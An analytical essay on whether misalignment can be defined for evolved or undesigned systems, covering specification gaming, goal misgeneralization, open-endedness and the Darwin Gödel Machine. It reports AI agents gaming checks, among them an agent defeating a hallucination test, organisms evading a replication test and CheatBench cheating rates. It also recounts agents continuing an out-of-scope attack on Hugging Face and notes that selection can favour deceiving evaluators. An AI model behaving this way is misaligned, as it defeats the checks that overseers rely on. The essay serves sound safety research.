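# Can misalignment be defined for systems shaped by selection rather than specification?

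## What misalignment compares and how selection differs from design

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from those intentions or values. This concern is older than the term. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces it at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

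Wiener assumed that someone gives a system its purpose. Some systems instead arise through selection, in which variants persist or copy themselves at different rates because of their traits. Such a system may have no designer and no written objective, in which case it is unclear what it could depart from.

Misalignment is hard to define partly because of its grammar. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that alignment is a binary relation, like "taller than". Anyone who calls a system misaligned must therefore say what they are judging and what standard it should match. The standard could be an intention, a function or a norm. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned with their intention, while critics call it misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness. Both can be right because they use different standards. A claim of misalignment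 that names no standard can't be right or wrong, and *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) accordingly describes "misalignment" as a term that often works as an "empty signifier", rhetorically strong but underspecified.

Researchers also differ in what they judge. Jha and colleagues find that some judge a model's measurable behaviour on a task, others the deployed system together with its social setting, and others the target that a future, far more capable system would optimise for. These choices affect what counts as progress. People who want reliable tools would welcome training a model to make fewer false statements, but people who fear an AI takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent.

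### Four definitions in current use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, has the broadest of the four definitions. It calls a system misaligned if the system has a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A box in the same chapter gives a narrower definition, about goals that conflict with the developers' intentions, and the glossary gives a wider one that adds human values and norms. These differences hardly matter for a commercial chatbot, but they determine whether the term applies to a system without a developer.

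Their example is an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. They call it misaligned in the sense that it produced outputs "no one intended". This condition is looser than their definition. An output can be unintended without conflicting with anyone's intention, and everything an undesigned system does is unintended.

Richard Ngo and Adam Bales wrote a shorter definition for *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes their definition, which calls goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". This definition doesn't mention a designer, but it does require that the system have goals, and it leaves open whose perspective counts as the human one. It also includes minor flaws, such as Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value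 on humans drinking green tea.

The other two definitions depend on a designer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises because of problems with the system's objectives. The clause about objectives separates misalignment from incompetence. If a system designed to make money on the stock market tries to do so but loses money because it misjudges a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because it was pursuing the objective its designer intended.

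Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, illustrates the same distinction with a chess program that tries to win but loses to mediocre opponents. Dung considers a system aligned when it has the goals its designers want it to have, and the test is whether the designer is happy that it has such goals. For a system to have a goal, Dung requires only that attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Good behaviour is not enough for alignment, because a designer might force a system with other goals to behave well. Dung also distinguishes alignment from whether AI is good for the world, because a system aligned with malicious designers could do great harm.

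| Definition | Object of the judgement | Standard | Does it need a designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Propensity to behave in certain ways | Intentions of developers, users, communities or society | Only where the standard is the developers' intentions |
| Ngo and Bales | Goals | What is desirable from a human perspective | No |
| Carlsmith | Behaviour that stems from the system's objectives | What the designers intend | Yes |
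| Dung | Goals | What the designers want | Yes |

Thorstad sums up what such definitions share as goals or behaviours that are "unintended or undesirable from a human perspective". These are two different standards. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but it matters here because only undesirability still applies when a system has no designer.

Carlsmith describes a smaller version of this problem in designed systems. If a robot reacts in some way to an asteroid impact, there may be no answer to whether its designers intended that reaction, because their plans never covered asteroids. Carlsmith suggests that "unwanted" or "would be unwanted" may fit such cases better, but declines to use these terms generally because they are too broad. Someone might want a StarCraft-playing program to help them find love, but its failure to do so is hardly misalignment. In a system that nobody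 designed, the problem arises for every input, because there were no designers' plans to cover any of them.

### A program that nobody designed

Suppose a botched software update leaves a fragment of code on a university's shared computers, and the fragment copies itself into whatever free memory it can reach. Some copies differ from their parent, and most of those stop working. Nobody chose a goal for the program or knows it is there.

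After many rounds of copying, one lineage of the program now stores the results of common calculations. This speeds up work in one department. Because the machines there run well, people seldom restart them, which gives the lineage more time to copy itself. But it keeps the stored results in the memory of other departments' machines, where it slows people's jobs and sometimes makes them fail. Is the program misaligned, and if so, with what?

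Real programs have evolved in similar ways. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) cites Tierra and Avida, two artificial-life platforms, as systems that run a genuine evolutionary process in software. For Grimmer, Darwinian theory applies wherever there is variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction or persistence, with or without DNA or flesh. The copying program meets these conditions because errors create variation, copies inherit their parent's errors along with the rest of its code, and some variants leave more copies than others because of what they do.

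Biologists describe the result with the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of a trait changes from one round to the next. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

where θ is the trait, θ̄ its average over the population, and w a variant's relative fitness, meaning its growth compared with the population's average growth. The covariance term captures change that comes from some variants outcopying others. The remaining term captures change that happens in the copying itself.

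In an invented example, 90 of 100 copies of the program take 1 megabyte of memory and 10 take 3, for an average of 1.2. Each small copy leaves one successor and each large copy leaves two. The next generation has 110 copies, 20 of them large, and the average is about 1.36 megabytes. That rise of about 0.16 is the covariance term. If copying errors also trimmed 0.05 megabytes from every successor, the other term would be −0.05 and the net rise about 0.11.

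Frank assumes only that w describes the actual changes in frequency, so an observer can calculate it afterwards by counting copies, without considering what anyone wanted. (Fitness more often means a variant's expected rate of copying, which can differ from its actual rate in a given round by chance.) The program takes more memory over time only because the variants that took more left more copies.

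### How gradient descent differs

Most current AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which starts with a loss function that people write. This is a formula that scores how bad the system's outputs are, such as how poorly it predicts the next word of a text. The computer runs the model on some examples, calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) moved slightly, and shifts them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times, typically adjusting a single model in place, with no population of rivals.

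People wrote the loss, so one can ask whether it captured what they wanted. The idea of specification gaming depends on being able to ask this, and the copying program has no written specification to ask it about.

The mathematics is a poor basis for the contrast, though, because on Frank's account natural selection and gradient descent are special cases of one formula. Frank shows that the covariance term equals the spread of the trait in the population multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. As the population bunches around a single value, that slope becomes a gradient, and the update takes the form that learning algorithms use. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, the common version that uses random batches of examples, faithfully simulates an asexual population once it has the right kind of noise. So the fact that a system evolved is not enough by itself to rule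 out calling it misaligned.

Training and selection differ in where the slope comes from. Frank separates a performance function, U, from fitness, w. The two coincide only when U includes every force that acts on the frequencies of the variants. In training, somebody writes down a U, whereas the copying program has only w. Many evolutionary systems fall between these cases because experimenters wrote part of the score or built the environment, and how much they wrote matters a good deal.

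Even when a system has a designer, selection can retain a strategy regardless of what the designer expected. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes a minimal simulated world in which a system could steer by its sensors, as one would expect a designer to prefer. Differential persistence kept a physical exploit instead, because the exploit prolonged persistence more effectively.

The same question may arise for mainstream AI. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, architecture and fine-tuning objectives as material that populations of models share, much as organisms share genes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, so that the traits of later systems depend on how well earlier ones propagated. In this model, design changes are deliberate rather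 than random mutations, and fitness need not rise over time without further assumptions. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, evolution selects for deception along with ability. The designers in such a lineage would be AI systems, so alignment with one's designer would give people little reassurance. Under Carlsmith's definition, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has built a fully aligned machine if it builds another with the same goal.

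### Four tests for a standard

None of the four definitions settles the case of the copying program. Carlsmith's and Dung's give no answer because the program has no designers. This is not a flaw in either definition; Dung says explicitly that the definition is a stipulation made for the problem of building AI. Ngo and Bales's definition gives an answer only if the program has goals, which it might on Dung's undemanding notion of a goal. The wider wording in the *International AI Safety Report* does apply, but it doesn't settle the case because one department gains from the program while others lose, and nobody has any intention about the program until somebody discovers it.

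To replace a designer's intention, a standard must therefore meet four conditions. It must be fixed before the outcome is known, and a system must be able to fail it. It must also apply where nobody intended anything, and count as failures the cases that people have reason to care about.

Großmann gives a reason to fix the standard early. An "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Anyone who picks among these after the damage can describe almost any harm as unintended. Courts face a similar temptation in negligence cases, so the law requires them to judge an action by what was knowable at the time. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the day. If Transformers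 later did severe harm, a standard based on eventual consequences would make it misaligned decades after it acted. The temptation is worse with the copying program. A researcher who loses a week of results could claim that the program was "supposed" to leave memory free, and there would be no record to contradict the claim.

A standard can be fixed early and still be impossible to fail. For example, every program meets the standard that it does what its code makes it do. If the standard is instead that someone intended the behavior, everything an undesigned program does fails it. In both cases, the result is known before anyone examines the program.

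The standard must work without intentions, which excludes Carlsmith's and Dung's definitions as worded. It also excludes talk of what evolution "wanted" from the program, unless that can be restated as facts about copying. "Would be unwanted" is a harder case because it requires no actual intention, only a claim about how people would react if they knew. A definition that uses this phrase must still specify which people, and how much of what they would dislike counts.

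Requiring that a standard concern something people have reason to care about rules out trivial standards. A rule that the program's length in bytes must stay an even number is fixed in advance, easy to break and independent of anyone's plans, but it is useless. The lost memory, by contrast, matters to the people in the slowed departments even before they have any idea of the cause. Still, not every harm has to count as misalignment. Großmann points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident, and that a misaligned one may do none.

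Fixing the standard early is in some tension with covering the right cases. A narrow rule written in advance will miss harms nobody foresaw, but a rule loose enough to cover them all lets people decide afterwards what it meant.

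## Specification gaming and the intent it presupposes

People who train AI systems have to turn a loosely defined goal into a narrow rule that a computer can score, and sometimes a system games the rule. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

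Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up a block and placing it is hard, so the arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. A fuller rule would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers easily miss conditions like these. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification too, because a designer who builds a faulty simulator has described the task wrongly.

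A system can go wrong even when the specification is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its negative rewards accumulating. In training, following the other bot had amounted to the same thing as visiting the spheres correctly.

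By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way consistent with some other goal. The capabilities condition excludes simple breakdowns, so the researchers don't count the case where they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. The system doesn't need an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one, but somebody has to choose the scoring function that gives the "intended goal".

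### Three levels of goals

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three concepts that can be used to describe both failures. The ideal objective is what the people running a search hope to get from it. The explicit incentive is the pressure that drives the search, such as a score. The agent incentive is what a system produced by the search pursues. Specification gaming exploits a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. In goal misgeneralization, the agent incentive departs from the explicit incentive.

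*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the upper levels, the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, diverged. A programmer named Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red, and rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent soon left the first room, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where rippling water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new screens. Whidden brought the incentive back in line with the objective by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be.

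In most machine learning, as Ecoffet and colleagues note, the explicit incentive directly translates the ideal objective. In open-ended search, it is more of a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something people want. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence might build a world in which organisms only have to survive and reproduce. The distinction between incentive and objective still applies there, because a person has a goal in mind. Ecoffet and colleagues stretch it further when they analyse biological evolution "as if" it had the ideal objective of producing beneficial general intelligence, an objective that belongs to researchers who would like to repeat the result.

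The top level is empty for the copying program. Its explicit incentive is whatever makes a variant leave more copies, and it may have an agent incentive if "goal" is defined broadly. The only possible gap is the lower one, between what selection favours and what the system pursues. The usual example is the gap between human desire and genetic fitness.

Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans leaves less room. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say that misalignment has two possible sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. They trace gaming to an incorrect specification, and misgeneralization to one that is underspecified, so that several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. (The 2022 paper called the specification in such cases correct, because every reward the agent received was right. The later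 paper adds that the training cases did not rule out the wrong goal.)

The paper makes this claim about models that people train by gradient descent, and it defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent. It is more reasonable to read its list as complete for designed systems than as a proof that no other kind can be misaligned. If the claim did extend to undesigned systems, they could never be misaligned, because a specification that doesn't exist can't be wrong or incomplete.

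### Why an undesigned system cannot game

The reasoning behind this can be set out in four premises:

1. A system games a specification only if it satisfies the specification as written and fails to bring about what its author intended.
2. Without a specification, there is nothing to satisfy.
3. Without an intent, there is nothing to fail.
4. An undesigned system has no specification and no intent behind it.

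It follows that an undesigned system cannot game a specification. The argument is valid, since such a system has neither a specification nor an intent behind it, and the lack of either would be enough. The conclusion applies only to gaming, and leaves open whether such a system could be misaligned by some other standard.

The definition in the opening premise matches how researchers measure gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's settings, a model must solve a programming problem where one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so passing every test shows that the model gamed the specification. *MONA* (2025) has a looser condition, that the agent earns a high reward in a way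 the designer "would not want if they understood". This still requires a designer, though it covers tricks that no designer considered.

Selection can't be gamed the way a written specification can, even if a critic treats "leave copies" as its specification. Nobody wrote that rule, so there is no author's purpose that it could express badly. It also has no loopholes, because a variant that copies itself faster by any means fully satisfies it. When the copying program fills the memory of other departments' machines, it is using one of the ways to survive, not getting around the rule.

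A more serious reply replaces the intent with mathematics. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, who compare a proxy reward with a true reward. The proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Let P(π) and T(π) be the expected proxy and true returns of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The condition is then:

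if P(π′) > P(π), then T(π′) ≥ T(π), for all policies π and π′ under consideration.

This formula has no term for a designer. For the copying program, P could be the number of copies a variant leaves, and T could be the amount of memory left free for people's jobs. The proxy would be hackable if some variant could leave more copies by taking more memory.

The condition, however, is symmetrical. If a change from π to π′ raises T and lowers P, the reverse change raises P and lowers T, which the condition forbids. So P is hackable relative to T whenever T is hackable relative to P. The formula can establish that two quantities conflict, but not which of them is the true reward. If the copy count is T and free memory is P, an administrator who frees memory by deleting copies is reward hacking. The designer's intent settles which function is T in a designed system, but a person who picks free memory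 as T in an undesigned one needs some other reason for the choice.

### Cheats and inventions in evolved systems

Evolved systems can game specifications when people choose how they are scored. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movement. The creatures that scored best were tall and rigid, and fell over, turning their height into speed. Some also somersaulted to get further. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

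Another anecdote concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

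Nobody designed the toppling bodies or the empty list, but both fit the definition of gaming because people wrote the fitness functions and hoped for something else. The argument about undesigned systems therefore applies to an evolved system only if nobody wrote its fitness function either.

Lehman and colleagues put other surprises in a separate category of "legitimate solutions" that exceeded expectations. In one experiment, Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether a nutrient lay beneath them and when to turn, but not where the trail ended. Stepping off the trail reduced their fitness, and the researchers expected even the best possible organism to overshoot by one step. One run produced an organism with a perfect score, which had evolved a step counter and stopped after a fixed number of steps, exactly where the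 trail ended.

It is hard to find anything except what the experimenters wanted that makes the step counter an invention and the empty list a cheat. Both results surprised people, so surprise doesn't separate them. Exploiting a bug doesn't separate inventions from cheats either. Some of Sims's other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, but the ones that fell over broke no physical law. Conversely, Babak Hodjat's team accepted an evolved program that relied on the order in which their software evaluated rules.

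Whether it is cheating to exploit a regularity that the experimenters overlooked seems to depend on what they wanted. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections scored well by reversing their most recent result. The researchers regarded this as a failure and randomised the order. The step counter also exploits a regularity, since it works only because the trail ends after a predictable number of steps. The clearest difference is that Ellefsen's team wanted to study learning, which the alternation allowed the networks to avoid, while Grabowski's team wanted organisms that reached the end of the trail.

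Holding up under wider testing might also distinguish inventions from cheats, but the evidence is mixed. Hodjat's program seems to fit this criterion. It had so few rules that the team suspected an exploit, but it then passed every possible case. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit could tell two signal frequencies apart only at the temperatures in the lab and on the particular chip used in the experiment, yet Lehman and colleagues list it among the successes. The cheat of growing a tall body and falling over, meanwhile, would work almost anywhere with gravity.

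The most awkward case is a six-legged robot from a project on recovering from damage. The researchers searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including one they thought impossible, in which no foot touched it. The search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues mention that this qualifies as zero foot contact only because the score excludes the first few tenths of a second. The robot therefore benefits from how the test handles the start of a trial, much as Sims's creatures did, but it counts as a success because the team wants robots that can keep walking on broken legs.

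Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar view from designed systems. They place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. They also point out that finding a loophole, which is a failure if the designer wanted something else, should please a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

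According to *MONA*, Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. This is right, but the judgement still depends on intent. The reward is perfect because winning under the rules is all the designers wanted, just as Hodjat's complete set of cases was all there was to the task. When the specification matches the intent, nobody has to ask about the intent. A few dozen selected anecdotes can't prove that nothing else separates gaming from good solutions, but the obvious alternatives fail on them, which supports the premise that a system can fail only relative to an intent.

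### Fixing the intent beforehand

If intent decides so much, it matters how people establish it. As mentioned earlier, Großmann worries about intentions being reconstructed after the damage, and concludes that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, it becomes an untestable, catch-all explanation for failure.

Stories about gaming are vulnerable to this because experimenters usually tell them after seeing the result. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and were asked in return why their model had allowed it. The unwritten intent is easy to believe here, since any physicist would have ruled out that answer if asked in advance. The step counter is a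 less clear case. If Grabowski's team had disliked it, they could have said just as plausibly that they had meant the organisms to sense their way along the trail.

Evidence of intent sometimes predates the outcome. Großmann cites an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised during the attack that it was unintended. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then continued, noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

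Großmann's remedy is to fix the target beforehand, and some experiments now do so. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between the proxy reward and the true objective into a simulated environment, so that researchers can measure exactly how a countermeasure affects that gap.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with language models. Each of its agent tasks sets up an expectation of honest work, plants a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines in advance which action counts as cheating. In one task, an agent must work independently on an open mathematical conjecture, while a background page links to an archive that supposedly contains a proof. Finding the link is allowed, but trying to read the archive is cheating. Across ten categories, the overall scores of nine agents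 ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The overall score is not purely a rate of cheating, because one category measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's views. A low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities the researchers planted.

The benchmark openly depends on intent. Phan and colleagues note that reading an existing proof may be a sensible way to handle an ordinary request but is cheating in an interview, even if the files in the workspace are identical. They also varied the wording of a chess task in which the agent could consult a chess engine. The original prompt said that the researchers wanted to measure agents' ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. The revised prompt referred to measuring chess ability "with other players". Changing this one sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's use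 of the engine from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, with twenty games in each condition. Some of the apparent cheating under the original prompt probably came from uncertainty about what people wanted.

Uncertainty can't explain all of the gaming. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the benchmark's prompts, GPT-6 Astra's average score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

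Fixing the target in advance also has a drawback, because a written target is another specification that can be gamed. Peter Krcah, whose experiments Lehman and colleagues describe, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then evolved into long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off and toppled headfirst, swinging the foot into the air. Once a check decides which variants reproduce, selection favours whatever passes the check, as Charles Ofria found with digital organisms that stopped replicating when they recognised his test. A target used only for judging avoids this problem, as long as the verdicts don't affect what gets copied.

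Nobody could have set a target for the copying program before it evolved. Once the university's administrators discover it, they could adopt a rule that no copy may hold memory that another job has requested. Recording which copies break the rule would give them a standard that later copies can fail. If they also delete those copies, they have begun to select, and their rule has become a specification with an intent behind it. A variant that released its memory only while the administrators' checking script was running would then be gaming that specification, although its ancestors had no specification to game.

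## How much intent remains under open-ended selection

Once the university's administrators start deleting copies of the program, they partly control its evolution, but they have no plan for what it should become. They only want it to stop using memory that other jobs need. Many researchers who run evolutionary systems have similarly limited aims. They set the conditions, perhaps forbid a few things, and leave the outcome open. How many ways such a system can fail depends on how much its makers still want from it.

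### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if it produces a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, programs or game strategies, that are both novel and learnable to that observer. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the system.

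Novelty means that

for all t and all T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, then for any future artifact there will be a later one that the observer finds harder to predict.

Learnability means that

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

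Suppose an administrator has studied the first ten lineages of the copying program. The program is novel if every later lineage is eventually followed by one whose code the administrator would find even harder to guess. It is learnable if studying fifteen lineages instead of ten would help the administrator guess the twentieth.

Together, the conditions exclude noise. Random static on a television is learnable, but it offers nothing new once viewers have learned its statistics. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, it stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next.

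Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, who finds nothing new in them. Observers also decide which features matter to them by choosing a loss. They must choose it without knowing the system, because otherwise they could pick a loss that gives the result they want.

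Open-endedness passes three of the four tests for a standard. Observers fix it in advance, it requires no intention, and a system can fail it. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, would fail it in the long run, because its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. Open-endedness doesn't pass the fourth test, which is to identify the failures that people care about. For example, a system that invented ever more surprising and instructive poisons would count as open-ended.

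A system can also be open-ended when people know exactly what they want from it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, although its designers simply wanted it to win. Lehman and colleagues instead use the word for selection with no specific target outcome or explicit fitness function. The copying program is open-ended in their sense even if it settles into one successful form and produces no more surprises. So we can infer little about the intent behind a system from how much novelty it produces.

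### What people still intend

A better way to order evolutionary systems is by what people want from them. At one end, people want a particular product. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where a breeder might mate the fastest horses. Similarly, an engineer who wants a robot to walk can score each candidate by how far it gets before falling. The score is a specification, and candidates often get high scores in ways the engineer didn't intend.

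Other researchers want variety because the steps that lead to a solution often don't resemble it, so a search that keeps only the best candidates so far can get stuck. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which favours candidates that differ from earlier ones and ignores how close they are to a goal. POET, another system that Hughes and colleagues describe, evolves simulated environments alongside the agents that must cope with them. It sometimes moves agents from one environment to another, and some agents eventually master environments that direct optimisation can't solve.

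People who search for variety can still be disappointed by what they get, as Whidden was when the Pokémon agent kept watching rippling water. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended search through mathematics might get stuck on obscure theorems. The makers of such a search presumably hope for theorems worth knowing, even though nobody can say in advance which ones it should find.

In artificial-life systems such as Tierra and Avida, people mostly intend to run an experiment. Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra as a kind of digital soup in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve there, as do parasites of parasites. For a researcher who wants to study evolution, a parasite is a finding rather than a malfunction. Researchers still influence what evolves through the conditions they choose. In Avida, for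 example, they don't decide which organisms reproduce, but they pick certain tasks, and organisms that perform those tasks run their code faster and therefore copy themselves faster.

At the far end is selection that nobody set up, as with the copying program.

| What people intend | Example | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A particular product | Robots bred to walk | A high score without walking |
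| Variety | Novelty search | Differences that interest nobody |
| An experiment | Tierra, Avida | Conditions that don't hold, so the results can't answer the question |
| Nothing | The copying program | Nothing, as far as intent goes |

### Organisms that played dead

Specification gaming can arise even when the intent concerns only the conditions. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms in Avida evolve to cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well by performing tasks and copying itself faster, or by becoming robust, so that mutations do less harm. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting any faster.

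Lehman and colleagues describe how he did it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Copying rates should never have improved. They stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so in the test they appeared not to reproduce. Back in the population, they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

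Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept improving, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

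Lehman and colleagues classify this story under misspecified fitness functions, although Ofria had written no score for the organisms to maximise. He had written a veto, which is still a specification, like the administrators' rule once they enforce it by deleting copies. The organisms gamed his specification by passing the test while defeating his intent, which was to keep copying rates constant.

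Ofria's intent was narrow, however. He had no particular organism in mind and wanted only to hold one variable constant while he studied another. In an ordinary Avida run, one would expect faster copying, and nobody would call it a failure. Lehman and colleagues compare the test to a predator, but nobody designed a real predator's habits for a purpose, so an animal that plays dead in front of one has no specification to game.

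The claim that undesigned systems can't game anything therefore applies only where nobody has written a rule that decides which variants survive. The absence of a fitness function isn't enough, because even a single veto introduces an intent, though only about what the veto was meant to prevent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines a search for variety with a definite target. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

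The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays the same throughout. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

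Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a mediocre agent can still have successful descendants. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a new version scored lower than its parent. A method that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far might have abandoned that lineage.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or without agents that improved their own ability to make changes, did worse. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered during its evolution. This suggests that it had become better at coding in general, not just at SWE-bench.

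People specified what the agents should be able to do, but not how they should be designed. The researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for keeping agents and picking parents, and the system could not change those rules. An agent could therefore game them.

In a separate run, the researchers tried to fix a fault where agents reported using tools they had never used. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another quickly scored a perfect 2 by defeating the check without fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It is ordinary specification gaming, and it shows that self-modification alone does not remove the intent needed to call something a cheat.

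According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Researchers still write measures of success, however. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of a clade, meaning an ancestor and its descendants. An agent that can rewrite its methods but must still do well on someone's measure is still constrained by that person's intent. It would be less constrained if it could change the measure.

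### Alignment certificates that expire

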